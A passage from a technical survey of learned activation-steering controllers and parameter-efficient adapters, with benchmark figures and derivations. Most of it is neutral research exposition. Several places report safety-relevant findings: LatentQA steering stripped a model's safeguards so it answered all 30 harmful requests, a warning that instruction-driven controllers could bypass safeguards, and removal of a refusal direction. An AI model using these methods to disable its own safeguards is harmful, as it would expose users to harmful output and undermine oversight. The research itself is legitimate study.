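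The integral and derivative terms bring modest gains. On 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, a classifier marked 4.17% of Gemma 2 2B's continuations as toxic without steering, 0.68% with the sequential proportional method and 0.51% with PID Steering. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. The two steering methods differ by at most about one standard deviation over ten runs. General knowledge scores fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama compared with no steering.

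### Adapting to the input without training

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the steering direction instead of the strength, without training a controller. For each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention block, it sorts the activations from good examples, such as truthful answers, into two to six clusters, and does the same for bad examples. It then pairs each bad cluster with a good one so that the directions between paired clusters are as similar to one another as possible. At run time, one version (nearest-cluster) uses the direction belonging to the cluster closest to the current activation. The other (min-perp) uses the direction that changes the activation's own orientation least.

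On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Wang and colleagues scored six models by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Min-perp improved this score by 34.2% on average and nearest-cluster by 28.5%, while the best method that applies the same edit rule to every input improved it by 17.4%. That method, which projects activations instead of adding a vector, did best on two of the six models. Input-dependent steering also reduced refusals such as "I have no comment" from Llama 2 7B, which gave them to 36.5% of questions without steering, 30.6% with a single fixed direction per head, and 8.1% with min-perp.

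Some of the benefit of learned controllers may therefore come simply from adapting to the input, which doesn't require gradient descent. IDEEA still requires some fitting, since it uses small classifiers to select the heads and a search to set the strength and the number of clusters. Adaptive steering also didn't always work best. On a set of malicious prompts, Llama 3 8B gave safe responses 74.0% of the time without steering, 84.7% with nearest-cluster steering, and 91.7% with a single fixed direction taken from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features.

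Wang and colleagues didn't compare IDEEA with WAS, AlphaSteer or PSR, so their results don't show how much a trained controller would add on the same task. IDEEA also steers every input and chooses only the direction, whereas AlphaSteer's main achievement was leaving harmless prompts almost untouched. AlphaSteer does this with a linear formula, which suggests that such selectivity depends more on having labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts than on having a large network.

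## Controllers that turn a written instruction into an activation edit

A controller such as AlphaSteer manages one behaviour. To make the same frozen model write in rhyme or avoid giving legal advice, a developer would have to collect new examples and fit a new controller. The Neural Programming Interface also needed a separate network for each goal. A newer group of controllers takes a written description of the behaviour as input, so one trained network can serve thousands of behaviours, including some it was not trained on. CoCon also took a second text as input, but that text supplied content to include rather than a description of how to answer.

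### HyperSteer

A hypernetwork is a network whose output serves as parameters for another network. Formally, it is a function H that maps a task t to parameters θ_t = H(t). Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, applied the idea to activation steering. Their task is a pair, the user's prompt x and a steering instruction s, and the output is a single steering vector, Δ = H(x, s). The main version works as follows:

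1. The frozen model processes the user's prompt, for example a request to explain how to sort a list of numbers, and the program records the residual stream at layer 20.
2. The hypernetwork processes the steering instruction, for example to use C++ syntax. It is a copy of the frozen model with the last layers removed (34 of 42 remain for Gemma 2 9B), and its weights are free to change in training.
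3. In every layer of the hypernetwork, an extra attention block gathers information from the recorded activations. This is cross-attention, in which the queries come from one network and the keys and values from another.
4. A small feed-forward network converts the hypernetwork's final vector at the last instruction token into Δ.
5. The program adds Δ to the frozen model's residual stream at layer 20, at every position.

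HyperSteer reads and writes the same layer, so the frozen model can in principle continue from layer 20 without the second run that an NPI requires.

The training data contain a response y for each pair, written to satisfy both the prompt and the instruction. The loss is the cross-entropy of that response under steering,

L = −Σ_i log p(y_i given x and the earlier tokens of y, with h + Δ in place of h).

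The gradient passes back through the frozen layers above layer 20 into the hypernetwork. The loss depends on the text the model would write, so the controller can't exploit an activation classifier, as it could in NPI training.

Sun and colleagues also tried two simpler versions. In the "no context" version, the hypernetwork receives only the instruction, so a given instruction always produces the same vector. In the "in-context" version, it receives the instruction followed by the user's prompt, but not the frozen model's activations. Both have more layers than the cross-attention version, so all three have about the same number of weights.

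### How AxBench scores steering

HyperSteer's training data and tests come from the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). AxBench starts from about 16,000 short descriptions of concepts, such as references to legal terminology. These descriptions are automatically generated labels for features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma 2. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers to ordinary requests, working the concept into each answer.

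In the test, the steered model answers ten requests per concept. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), follows the request (I) and reads as fluent text (F). The score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which also runs from 0 to 2.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which one zero rating reduces the whole score to zero. The concept was numbers and their formatting, and the user asked how to care for a wooden table. The unsteered model gave sensible advice, rated C = 0, I = 2 and F = 1. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0 because 1/C grows without limit as C approaches zero. A steered answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scored 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, although it assigned "1 for oil application, 2 for cleaning the surface", which is arguably worse advice.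 AxBench therefore measures whether a method can insert an arbitrary concept without ruining the answer, not whether the result is more useful or safer. Wu and colleagues add that the concept labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

The original results were discouraging for activation steering. On Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, prompting scored 1.075, using a steering prompt that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each concept. The best fine-tuning method scored 0.777. ReFT-r1, which trains a separate vector for each concept, scored 0.630, difference of means 0.322, and sparse autoencoder features 0.191. The steering methods scored this low even though the experimenters tried 14 strengths for each concept and chose the best on half of the requests before scoring the other half. For every steering method, greater strength lowered the rating for following the request.

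### HyperSteer on seen and unseen instructions

| AxBench score, Gemma 2 9B | Instructions seen in training | Unseen instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, no context | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, in-context | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 1.091 | 0.934 |

The user's prompts were new in both columns. HyperSteer roughly matched prompting on instructions from its training set but fell clearly behind on unseen instructions, which are what a general-purpose controller is meant to handle. Still, its score of 0.934 on unseen concepts was well above the 0.630 of ReFT-r1, which trains on examples of each concept. Access to the frozen model's activations accounts for much of this, since the in-context version, which receives the same prompt as text, scored 0.760.

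The comparison with prompting may slightly overstate HyperSteer's performance, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the responses that HyperSteer learned to reproduce and judged the results. Sun and colleagues found that training on these responses gave better scores than training on Gemma's own, and they suspect that GPT-4o-mini may give higher scores to its own text.

Performance on unseen instructions rose with the number of training instructions, from 10 up to about 16,000. The growth was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in data brought a similar gain. The cost per instruction also fell. Training one ReFT-r1 vector took about 666 trillion operations. For HyperSteer to reach the same loss, the cost per instruction followed the fitted curve

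87.7 + 1,521 · e^(−0.0034c) trillion operations,

where c is the number of training instructions. That is about 1,560 trillion for ten instructions and 88 trillion for several thousand. The two methods break even at about 280 instructions, so a developer with a handful of fixed goals would do better to train separate vectors.

Sun and colleagues tested parts of the design on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, using only ten test concepts. Initialising the hypernetwork with the frozen model's weights instead of random ones raised the score from 0.601 to 0.733 on seen instructions and from 0.582 to 0.623 on unseen ones. Cutting the hypernetwork from 20 layers to 2 lowered the score slightly on seen instructions (0.733 to 0.707) and more on unseen ones (0.623 to 0.549), so the extra layers apparently help most with new instructions. In the no-context version, training the hypernetwork to reproduce ready-made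 ReFT-r1 vectors worked about as well as training it on text.

### FLAS replaces the vector with a flow

HyperSteer computes Δ once and applies it to every token. FLAS, the method of Jin and colleagues, computes a new edit for each token, in several small steps. Its network outputs a velocity v(h, t, c), which gives the direction and speed at which an activation h should move at time t, given a concept description c. FLAS starts from the ordinary activation h_0 and takes N steps:

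h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c).

The total time T sets the strength. If v were the same everywhere, this would be ordinary activation steering with α = T.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of taking several steps. Suppose v = 1 − h, so the velocity shrinks as the activation approaches 1, and let T = 1.5 and N = 3. Each step then covers half the remaining distance to 1. An activation at 0 moves to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, while one that starts at 0.8 moves only to 0.975 after all three steps. A single step of size 1.5 would take the activation at 0 to 1.5, overshooting 1.

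The velocity network is a single transformer-style layer that attends to the concept description, encoded by the frozen model's first two layers, and to the activations at earlier positions. Its main loss is the same cross-entropy as HyperSteer's, with T drawn at random between 0.5 and 2 so that the flow works at different strengths. A second loss penalises similar velocities for different concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a broader comparison of steering methods, groups FLAS with HyperSteer as a hypernetwork-based method, although FLAS outputs the edit itself rather than a reusable vector.

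Jin and colleagues tested FLAS with the same flow time, T = 2, for every concept. On unseen instructions with Gemma 2 2B, FLAS scored 1.015, compared with 0.762 for prompting and 0.608 for HyperSteer. With Gemma 2 9B, FLAS scored 1.113, prompting 1.091 and HyperSteer 0.934. Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned method to outperform prompting consistently on AxBench.

This claim is weak for the larger model. The lead over prompting is 0.022, while Jin and colleagues' analysis of the smaller model shows that a different sample of 100 concepts can easily shift the score by up to 0.038. They also took the prompting score from earlier work that used other test concepts, and they allowed answers of 256 tokens, while AxBench allows 128. *DIAL* (2026), a later paper on a rival controller, retested the published FLAS network for Gemma 2 9B with the 128-token limit. The network scored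 0.997 on seen concepts and 0.987 on unseen ones, below the 1.049 and 1.060 that the paper reports for prompting.

The size of the frozen model probably explains part of the difference. Larger models follow written instructions better, and prompting improved far more than FLAS did when the model grew to 9 billion weights. Any advantage of FLAS may therefore disappear in models much larger than these two, which date from 2024.

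The evidence that the edit should vary is better. On the 2B model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and more steps did not raise the score significantly. The edits at different tokens of the same text also pointed in quite different directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.29, while a fixed vector would give 1.

A given flow time T does not correspond to a fixed strength of a trait in the model's behaviour. *Persona Dosing* (2026) therefore measures how strongly the trait appears at different flow times and uses the resulting curve to convert a requested level into a value of T.

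*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow, a network that turns random noise into activations that fit a description, without passing gradients through the frozen model. To edit an activation, it runs the flow partway back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the desired behaviour. With Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 85.9 to 90.8. On prompts with ten written constraints, the rate of satisfied constraints rose only from 10.4% to 13.1%, and on prompts with five it stayed at 21.5%. Shi and colleagues did not compare UniSteer with prompting on the concept or persona tests.

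### DIAL learns from the prompted model

HyperSteer and FLAS learn from answers that another model wrote, and those answers either contain the concept or don't. DIAL's training signal comes from the frozen model itself and covers intermediate levels. The model computes the next-token probabilities twice, with the instruction in the prompt and without it. The target for an adherence level α is

p_α(token) ∝ p_without(token)^(1−α) · p_with(token)^α.

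Suppose only two tokens are possible, and an instruction to be brief raises the probability of the token that ends the answer from 0.2 to 0.8. That token's target probability is 0.5 at α = 0.5, 0.8 at α = 1, and about 0.98 at α = 2. Classifier-free guidance samples directly from these targets but needs two forward passes per token. DIAL trains a small network to produce nearly the same effect in one pass.

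At each token, the network attends to the frozen model's activations for the instruction and to the 16 most recent edited activations. It outputs a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ that depends on α. The program computes

h′ = h + max(0, τ − u · h) · u

and then adjusts the vector's length. An activation that already lies far enough along u gets no edit, which avoids the overshoot of a fixed vector. In training, the steered model writes its own answers, and the loss compares its probabilities with the target at every token.

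On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, DIAL at α = 2 scored 1.059 on seen concepts and 1.036 on unseen ones, about level with prompting. With the instruction also in the prompt, DIAL at α = 1 scored 1.198 on seen concepts and 1.218 on unseen ones. Direct classifier-free guidance scored 1.115 on unseen concepts.

DIAL did less well on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Gemma 2 9B satisfied 9.6% of the prompts when the instruction was withheld, 53.8% when only DIAL received it, and 72.8% when it was in the prompt. Prompting and DIAL together reached 77.4%. The best combination of the two beat prompting alone on five of six models.

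At α = 1, the target is the prompted model, so a perfect copy would match prompting. But DIAL scored 0.765 on unseen concepts, against 1.060 for prompting, and 44.4% on IFEval, against 72.8%. DIAL evidently lost a large part of the instruction's effect. It is unclear whether the limit is the network's size, its training, or the restriction to edits at a single layer.

### Whether a nine-billion-weight controller is small

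| Controller for Gemma 2 9B | Trained weights | Training time (GPU-hours) | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 9.2 billion | 102 | Processing the prompt takes 3.2 times as long; later tokens are unaffected |
| FLAS | 255 million | 19 | Processing the prompt takes 1.6 times as long, and each later token 1.4 times |
| DIAL | 20.6 million | 4 | Total output per second falls by 1–4% |

The training times and DIAL's running cost come from *DIAL*, and the other running costs from Jin and colleagues, who used different hardware.

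HyperSteer is a learned controller about as large as the model it controls. By comparison, the first NPI was about 12% of the size of GPT-2 small, and FLAS is about 3% of the size of Gemma 2 9B. HyperSteer adds almost nothing to the time per token because the frozen model still receives only a single vector. But the operator needs memory for a second model, and inspecting the controller means studying a network as complex as the one it steers. Only the no-context version, the weakest of the three, would let an operator compute a vector once, store it and unload the hypernetwork.

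Putting the instruction in the prompt instead needs no training and no access to the weights, and it did better than HyperSteer on unseen instructions. HyperSteer hardly saves computation either, because a network of the same size must still process the instruction. Jin and colleagues point out that AxBench's prompting involves an easily overlooked call to GPT-4o-mini for each new concept. However, HyperSteer and FLAS were trained on over a million responses from GPT-4o-mini, while DIAL needs no written responses.

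Sun and colleagues motivate HyperSteer partly by the weaknesses of prompting, such as jailbreaks and forgotten instructions. These weaknesses would be good reasons to move an instruction out of the prompt, but HyperSteer's results don't show whether doing so helps with them, because AxBench contains neither hostile users nor long conversations. *DIAL* reports an advantage in longer conversations, where an instruction given once tends to lose its effect while the controller keeps acting at every token.

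There is better evidence for the benefit of adjustable strength. As the strength α rose from 0.5 to 2, DIAL's average concept rating rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42, whereas writing the desired level into the prompt did not give fine control. The gains from combining DIAL with a prompt suggest that these controllers are more useful as a supplement to written instructions than as a replacement.

A controller that accepts any description also accepts harmful ones. Sun and colleagues warn that attackers could use their controller to get around a model's safeguards, and Shi and colleagues recommend filtering the descriptions.

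### LatentQA, a loss written in words

In *LATENTQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) use language to define the training objective instead of the edit. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B, called the decoder, to answer questions about the original model's activations. Given activations from layer 15 and a question about how the assistant will speak, the decoder might answer "Like a pirate."

To control the model, a developer writes the desired answer, and the loss is

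L = −log p(answer given activations and question).

The decoder's gradient shows how to change the activations so that the decoder would give a chosen answer. Repeated steps along it would steer the model much as PPLM does, but with a decoder that can process sentences instead of a classifier for one attribute.

In practice, Pan and colleagues used the gradient to train a LoRA in the frozen model's layers up to the 15th, because the controlled model then takes much less compute to run. This makes LatentQA a borderline case, since its decoder is trained and separate but, like the NPI's classifier, plays no part at run time. The LoRA controls the model instead, and each new instruction needs its own training run, whereas HyperSteer needs only a forward pass.

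LatentQA had modest effects on ordinary goals. On pairs of sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype, the model preferred the stereotyped one 64.3% of the time without control, 67.9% with a prompt to be unbiased, and 60.9% with LatentQA. For positive sentiment, LatentQA scored 2.83 on a five-point scale, about the same as a prompt (2.80) and below a method that trains the model to imitate a steering vector (3.19). LatentQA was much more effective at removing safeguards. With goals such as being a rogue chemist, the model gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests in a test, compared with none before LatentQA was applied.

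## Adapters and learned prompts, and how far activation injection can imitate them

LatentQA stores its control in a LoRA. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls LoRA the industry standard for adapting a model's weights. Steering vectors and NPIs are alternatives to LoRA and learned prompts, since all of these methods add a few trained numbers to a frozen model. For small changes, an activation edit can reproduce much of what an adapter does, and in a single attention head it can exactly reproduce the effect of an added prompt token.

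### Five methods in one layer

Suppose a layer works on vectors of d = 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and contains a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, which has 16.8 million weights.

The bottleneck adapter, which *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) built into transformers, reduces an activation to r numbers, applies a nonlinear function φ and expands the result to full size:

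h′ = h + Bφ(Ah + a) + b.

The h at the front is a skip connection, so an adapter whose weights are all zero changes nothing. The original design has two adapters in every layer and also retrains the layer's normalisation.

LoRA, which computes Wh + BAh, starts with B at zero, so it also changes nothing when training begins.

Learned prompts leave the layers alone and lengthen the input. In prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced, the model receives

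(s_1, …, s_p, x_1, …, x_n),

where the x are the token vectors of the user's text and the s are trained vectors that needn't correspond to any word. Prefix tuning trains such vectors for every layer, replacing whatever the model would have computed at those p positions. It is the more powerful of the two, because every learned prompt has an equivalent prefix but not the other way round.

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, trains an edit to the residual stream. Its main version in *ReFT* (2024), called LoReFT, computes

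h′ = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh),

where the r rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along those directions, and Ah + b gives their replacements. Everything perpendicular to the rows of R stays the same. With R = (1, 0), A = (0, 0) and b = 3, for example, both (1, 5) and (10, 5) become (3, 5). The steering vector (2, 0) would turn them into (3, 5) and (12, 5).

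| Method | Trained numbers in the example layer | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapter, r = 8 | 2dr + r + d = 69,640 | Applies a nonlinear correction to each token |
| LoRA on W, r = 8 | 2dr = 65,536 | Can change how attention compares tokens, and can merge into W |
| LoReFT, r = 8 | 2dr + r = 65,544 | Overwrites chosen directions at chosen positions |
| Prompt tuning, 16 vectors | None (16d = 65,536 at the input) | Works through the input alone |
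| Prefix tuning, 16 vectors | 16d = 65,536 | Gives attention new vectors to read at every layer |

A trained steering vector with its own strength needs only 4,097 numbers, by the count in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026).

The methods also differ in the overhead they add at inference. An unmerged adapter adds sequential steps. *LoRA* measured a slowdown of 21–30% in GPT-2 medium for a single short input, but only 2–3% for a large batch. A merged LoRA adds no computation, but one batch can't easily serve users who need different LoRAs. Learned prompts can vary within a batch because each is part of its own user's input, but they take up space in the context.

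Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matches full retraining once a model has billions of weights, but this doesn't hold for every task. *LoRA* reports that, on the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, prompt tuning came within a point of full retraining at judging whether one sentence follows from another (88.6% against 89.5%). At turning questions into database queries, it scored 63.1%, compared with 70.1% for prefix tuning, 73.2% for the larger of two bottleneck adapters, 73.4% for a small LoRA and 73.8% for full retraining. Longer prompts didn't help, because accuracy fell with more than 256 vectors at the input or 32 at each layer.

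### Why ReFT sits on the border

ReFT is both an adapter and a form of activation injection. LoRA can't act on the residual stream itself, as *ReFT* points out, because the stream has no weight matrix to add to. A simpler version called DiReFT therefore applies LoRA's two thin matrices directly to the activation:

h′ = h + B(Ah + b).

Several controllers from earlier sections are special cases of these formulas. If A equals R in LoReFT, the two cancel and the edit becomes Rᵀb, a constant steering vector. If A and b are zero, the edit removes the component along R, which is how experimenters remove the refusal direction. AlphaSteer's edit, (u · h)r, is DiReFT at rank 1 with b = 0, and the PSR gate adds a ReLU. A bottleneck adapter on the residual stream is DiReFT with a nonlinear function in the middle.

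The remaining difference is mostly where the edit acts. Ordinary adapters process every token, whereas ReFT edits a fixed number of positions at the start and end of the prompt, so the computation it adds doesn't grow with the length of the text. It used 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters than LoRA and led the comparison on common-sense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding. *ReFT* doesn't report the same lead on arithmetic.

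### A small weight change written as an activation change

Adila and colleagues ask which activation edit would have the same effect as fine-tuning. They start with the gated feed-forward block found in most recent models,

GLU(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors element by element. W_g and W_u expand the activation, and W_d maps the result back to the original size.

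Suppose a controller changes the block's input by a small amount Δh. By the product rule, and ignoring terms of second order, the output changes by

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)].

If fine-tuning changes the three matrices by small amounts instead, the output changes by

(ΔW_d)m + W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ ((ΔW_g)h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ ((ΔW_u)h)].

The two brackets have the same form, with W_g Δh in place of (ΔW_g)h and W_u Δh in place of (ΔW_u)h. The remaining term, (ΔW_d)m, has no counterpart in the first expression because an edit before the block can reach the output only through the unchanged W_d. If W_d writes nothing in some direction of the residual stream, no Δh can make the block write there, but a change to W_d can.

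The brackets have the same form but need not be equal. They agree term by term only if one Δh satisfies both W_g Δh = (ΔW_g)h and W_u Δh = (ΔW_u)h. Each matrix usually has several times as many rows as h has entries, so there are far more equations than unknowns. The derivation is therefore better evidence about where to put an edit than about how closely an edit before the block can copy fine-tuning.

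An edit after the feed-forward block can supply (ΔW_d)m directly. Adila and colleagues instead edit after the whole layer, once the model has added the block's output back to the residual stream, a position they call "post-block". The two positions are equivalent for a constant vector, since the order of addition doesn't matter, but they differ for an edit that depends on its input. Directly after the feed-forward block, an adapter receives only that block's output, which made up 40–70% of the size of the layer's full output in the Llama model they measured. After the whole layer, it also receives what attention and the earlier layers contributed, so it can make up for changes that fine-tuning would have made to attention.

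The later position has a cost, because the adapter can no longer treat the feed-forward output separately. If it tries to copy a linear edit of that output alone, the smallest possible relative error is

Σ_i (σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²) sin²θ_i.

Here σ_i² measures how much of the edit follows its i-th main pattern across the data, and θ_i is the angle between that pattern and the matching one in the full stream. If two patterns account for 80% and 20% of the edit, with angles of 0° and 30°, the error is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%.

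### Where weight and activation changes differ

A two-dimensional example from the same paper shows a difference that remains wherever the edit goes. The input is a number x that lies along the first axis, the feed-forward block computes F(x) = ReLU(x) on the same axis, and the layer's output is

(x + F(x), 0).

Fine-tuning the matrix that writes F(x) can produce (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)), but it can't rescale the first x, which arrives through the skip connection. A linear edit after the layer receives only the sum x + F(x), so it can produce (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))) but can't separate x from F(x).

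Suppose the first coordinate should be 2x + F(x), which is 3 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1. Fine-tuning fails at x = −1, where F(x) is zero and the output stays at −1. The activation edit also fails, because it would need β₁ = 1.5 at x = 1 and β₁ = 2 at x = −1. The two methods together succeed by halving F(x) and then doubling the sum, since 2(x + 0.5F(x)) = 2x + F(x).

A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so x and F(x) seldom lie on the same line, and an activation edit may be able to separate them. Adila and colleagues note that doing so could require very large weights.

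The example suggests training both kinds of change at once. Joint training alone brought little benefit, because the LoRA and the activation adapter learned nearly the same directions early in training. The remedy was to remove the part of the activation adapter's output that lies in the column space of LoRA's matrix B.

### How close the activation edits came

The trained edit has the form h + W₂φ(W₁h) and acts after every layer. At rank 8 in Llama 3.1 8B, it has 2.1 million parameters, under 0.03% of the model. Across six tests of reasoning, mathematics and long lists, Adila and colleagues report average accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% of the parameters.

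| Average difference from full fine-tuning, in points | LoRA | Edit after every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −0.9 |

According to the paper's summary, the edits consistently outperform LoRA, but LoRA was ahead on Qwen. LoRA would also have been ahead on Gemma without ListOps, a test of long nested list operations on which it lost 12.2 points. However, the edits trained only about a tenth as many parameters as LoRA, even where they were less accurate.

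This is a strong result for trained edits that depend on the input and act at every layer, and such edits could equally be called adapters. A single trained vector per layer, which is closer to ordinary steering, scored about 2 to 5 points below full fine-tuning on average. All six tests measured accuracy on tasks with a definite answer, so they provide little evidence about safety. The theory also covers only small changes, and Adila and colleagues warn that the match may not hold for larger ones.

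Training both kinds of change together brought gains of up to 3.8%. That figure appears to come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where Llama 3.2 1B scored 88.5% with both and 84.7% with a rank-8 LoRA. But a rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more trained parameters than the combination, reached 88.4% alone. Across nine model-test pairs, the combination beat the rank-16 LoRA in five, tied in one and lost in three. It won by at most 0.6 points and lost by as much as 5.0. Most of the 3.8% gain therefore seems to come from having more parameters rather than from combining the two kinds of change.

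### What a prefix cannot do

Learned prompts have a different limit. In an ordinary pretrained model, a prefix can't change how an attention head divides its attention among the words of the text. This is true even though a trained vector is in principle far more expressive than a word, since it can take infinitely many values. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) construct a transformer, with weights chosen for the purpose, in which one trained vector can specify any mapping from an input token to an output token.

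An attention head gives each token a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose the exponentials for two words are 3 and 1, so that their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A prefix vector with an exponential of 4 takes half of the total and leaves the words with 0.375 and 0.125. The ratio is still 3 to 1. No prefix can alter it, because a prefix only adds to the sum by which all the exponentials are divided. If t is the head's original output at some position and α is the share of attention that the prefix takes there, the new output is

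t′ = (1 − α)t + αW_V s,

where W_V s is the prefix's value vector. Within one attention layer, then, a prefix of length one scales down the old output and adds a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. A longer prefix adds a mixture of several fixed vectors. LoRA can change the matrices that produce the scores, and so it can change the ratio itself.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. A single-layer model had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix reached 0%. A second model had learned four tasks, but its input didn't indicate which one to perform. A prefix could make it perform any of the four with 90–98% accuracy.

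Prefixes could also combine skills the model already had. In a 40-layer model, a 12-vector prefix made the model sort digits and then add one to each, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs, which the model had never learned. The small number of parameters can't explain this failure, because in a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA with as many trained parameters as the prefix learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while the prefix got 0%.

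The limit on attention is exact only within one layer, because a prefix changes that layer's output and therefore what the next layer attends to. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that prefixes alter attention patterns considerably in large models but still perform badly. They attribute the poor performance to competition for attention between the prefix and the text. In the example above, the prefix took 50% of the attention. If the text grows until its exponentials sum to 396, the same prefix gets only 1%. A longer prefix helps with long texts but can take too much attention away from short ones.

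Their method removes the trained part from this competition. It leaves the attention output o unchanged and adds φ(q)ᵀM to it, where q is the current token's query, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and M is a trained matrix. In tests with few training examples, the method scored on average 29.4 points higher than prefix tuning and 8.1 points higher than LoRA. It is arguably no longer a prompt, since it adds a computed vector to an activation.

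Theoretical work supports the view that learned prompts mainly bring out what a model can already do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two examples that share a token and that a one-layer transformer can't memorise through prompt tuning. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), the amount of new information any transformer can learn this way is limited however long the prompt, and the number of separate items it can memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained model as a Bayesian predictor and a prompt as evidence about which task it faces. This evidence can shift belief among tasks the predictor already considers possible but can't add a new one, so some tasks require changes to the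 weights.

These limits may matter little for refusal, because a chat model can already refuse and a learned prompt only has to trigger that behavior. Petrov and colleagues also see an advantage in these limits, since a prefix can't erase a model's skills the way full fine-tuning can. By the same reasoning, they take successful adversarial prompts as a sign that safety training hides unwanted skills instead of removing them.

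### Editing one token to match an added prompt token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that a steering vector can act like a prompt in the case of one attention head. They compare adding a prompt token p after the user's text with adding a vector r to the activation of the text's last token, t.

Let a_t and a_p be the exponentials of the two tokens' scores, and v_t and v_p their values. For the head's output to be the same in both cases, it is enough that the edited token does the work of both. Its new exponential a′ and value v′ should satisfy

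a′ = a_t + a_p and v′ = (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p).

Suppose the rest of the text has a total exponential of 2 and a value of 0, while a_t = 1, v_t = 1, a_p = 3 and v_p = 5. With the prompt token, the head outputs (1 × 1 + 3 × 5) / (2 + 1 + 3) = 16/6. The edited token needs a′ = 4 and v′ = 4, which also gives (4 × 4) / (2 + 4) = 16/6.

One vector r has to produce both changes. Moving the activation of t part of the way towards that of p gives the right value but usually the wrong score. The controller must then correct the score without disturbing the value. This is possible if there is a direction z such that

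W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h)ᵀ W_K z ≠ 0,

where h is the activation of the token that is doing the attending, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's query, key and value matrices. The first condition means that z has no effect on the value, and the second that it does affect the score. Under these conditions, and with all other activations held fixed, an exact match exists.

The match can fail for a different attending token. Suppose a later token has the same scores except that a_p is now 1. With the prompt token, the head outputs (1 + 5) / 4 = 1.5. The edited token still has a value of 4, but the correct average is now 3. Even if its exponential were the required 2, the head would output 8/4 = 2 instead of 1.5.

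The match still holds if the new query differs from the old one only in directions perpendicular to both W_K r and the difference between the two tokens' keys. If the head's queries have 128 dimensions, they can change in at least 126 independent directions. But the excluded directions are the ones that determine how strongly a token attends to the prompt. If the new query falls outside the permitted set, the error is at most proportional to its distance from that set.

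Longer prompts add constraints. With 20 prompt tokens and one edited token, up to 21 of the 128 directions can break the match. Spreading the same vector over more tokens doesn't help, since each token can add its own constraint. As expected, in measurements on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the error was very small inside the permitted set and grew with distance from it. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt or edited tokens.

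The theorem does not show that a steering vector is equivalent to a prompt in the whole model. The heads of a layer have different attention weights but all receive the same edited activation, so one r would have to satisfy a separate set of conditions for each head. Each layer would also need its own vector. A real prompt changes the activations of later tokens, which the theorem holds fixed, and then changes the words the model writes. Because r depends on the particular text and prompt, it isn't a reusable vector for a behaviour. Zhu and Zhu do not address equivalence across the full model.

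### Steering only the first few tokens

A prompt acts from the beginning of the context and its influence lasts, whereas most steering methods inject their vector again at every generated token. Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering trains no prefix, despite its name. It adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the next few tokens.

In one example, a user asked how to synthesise a dangerous opioid. Steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

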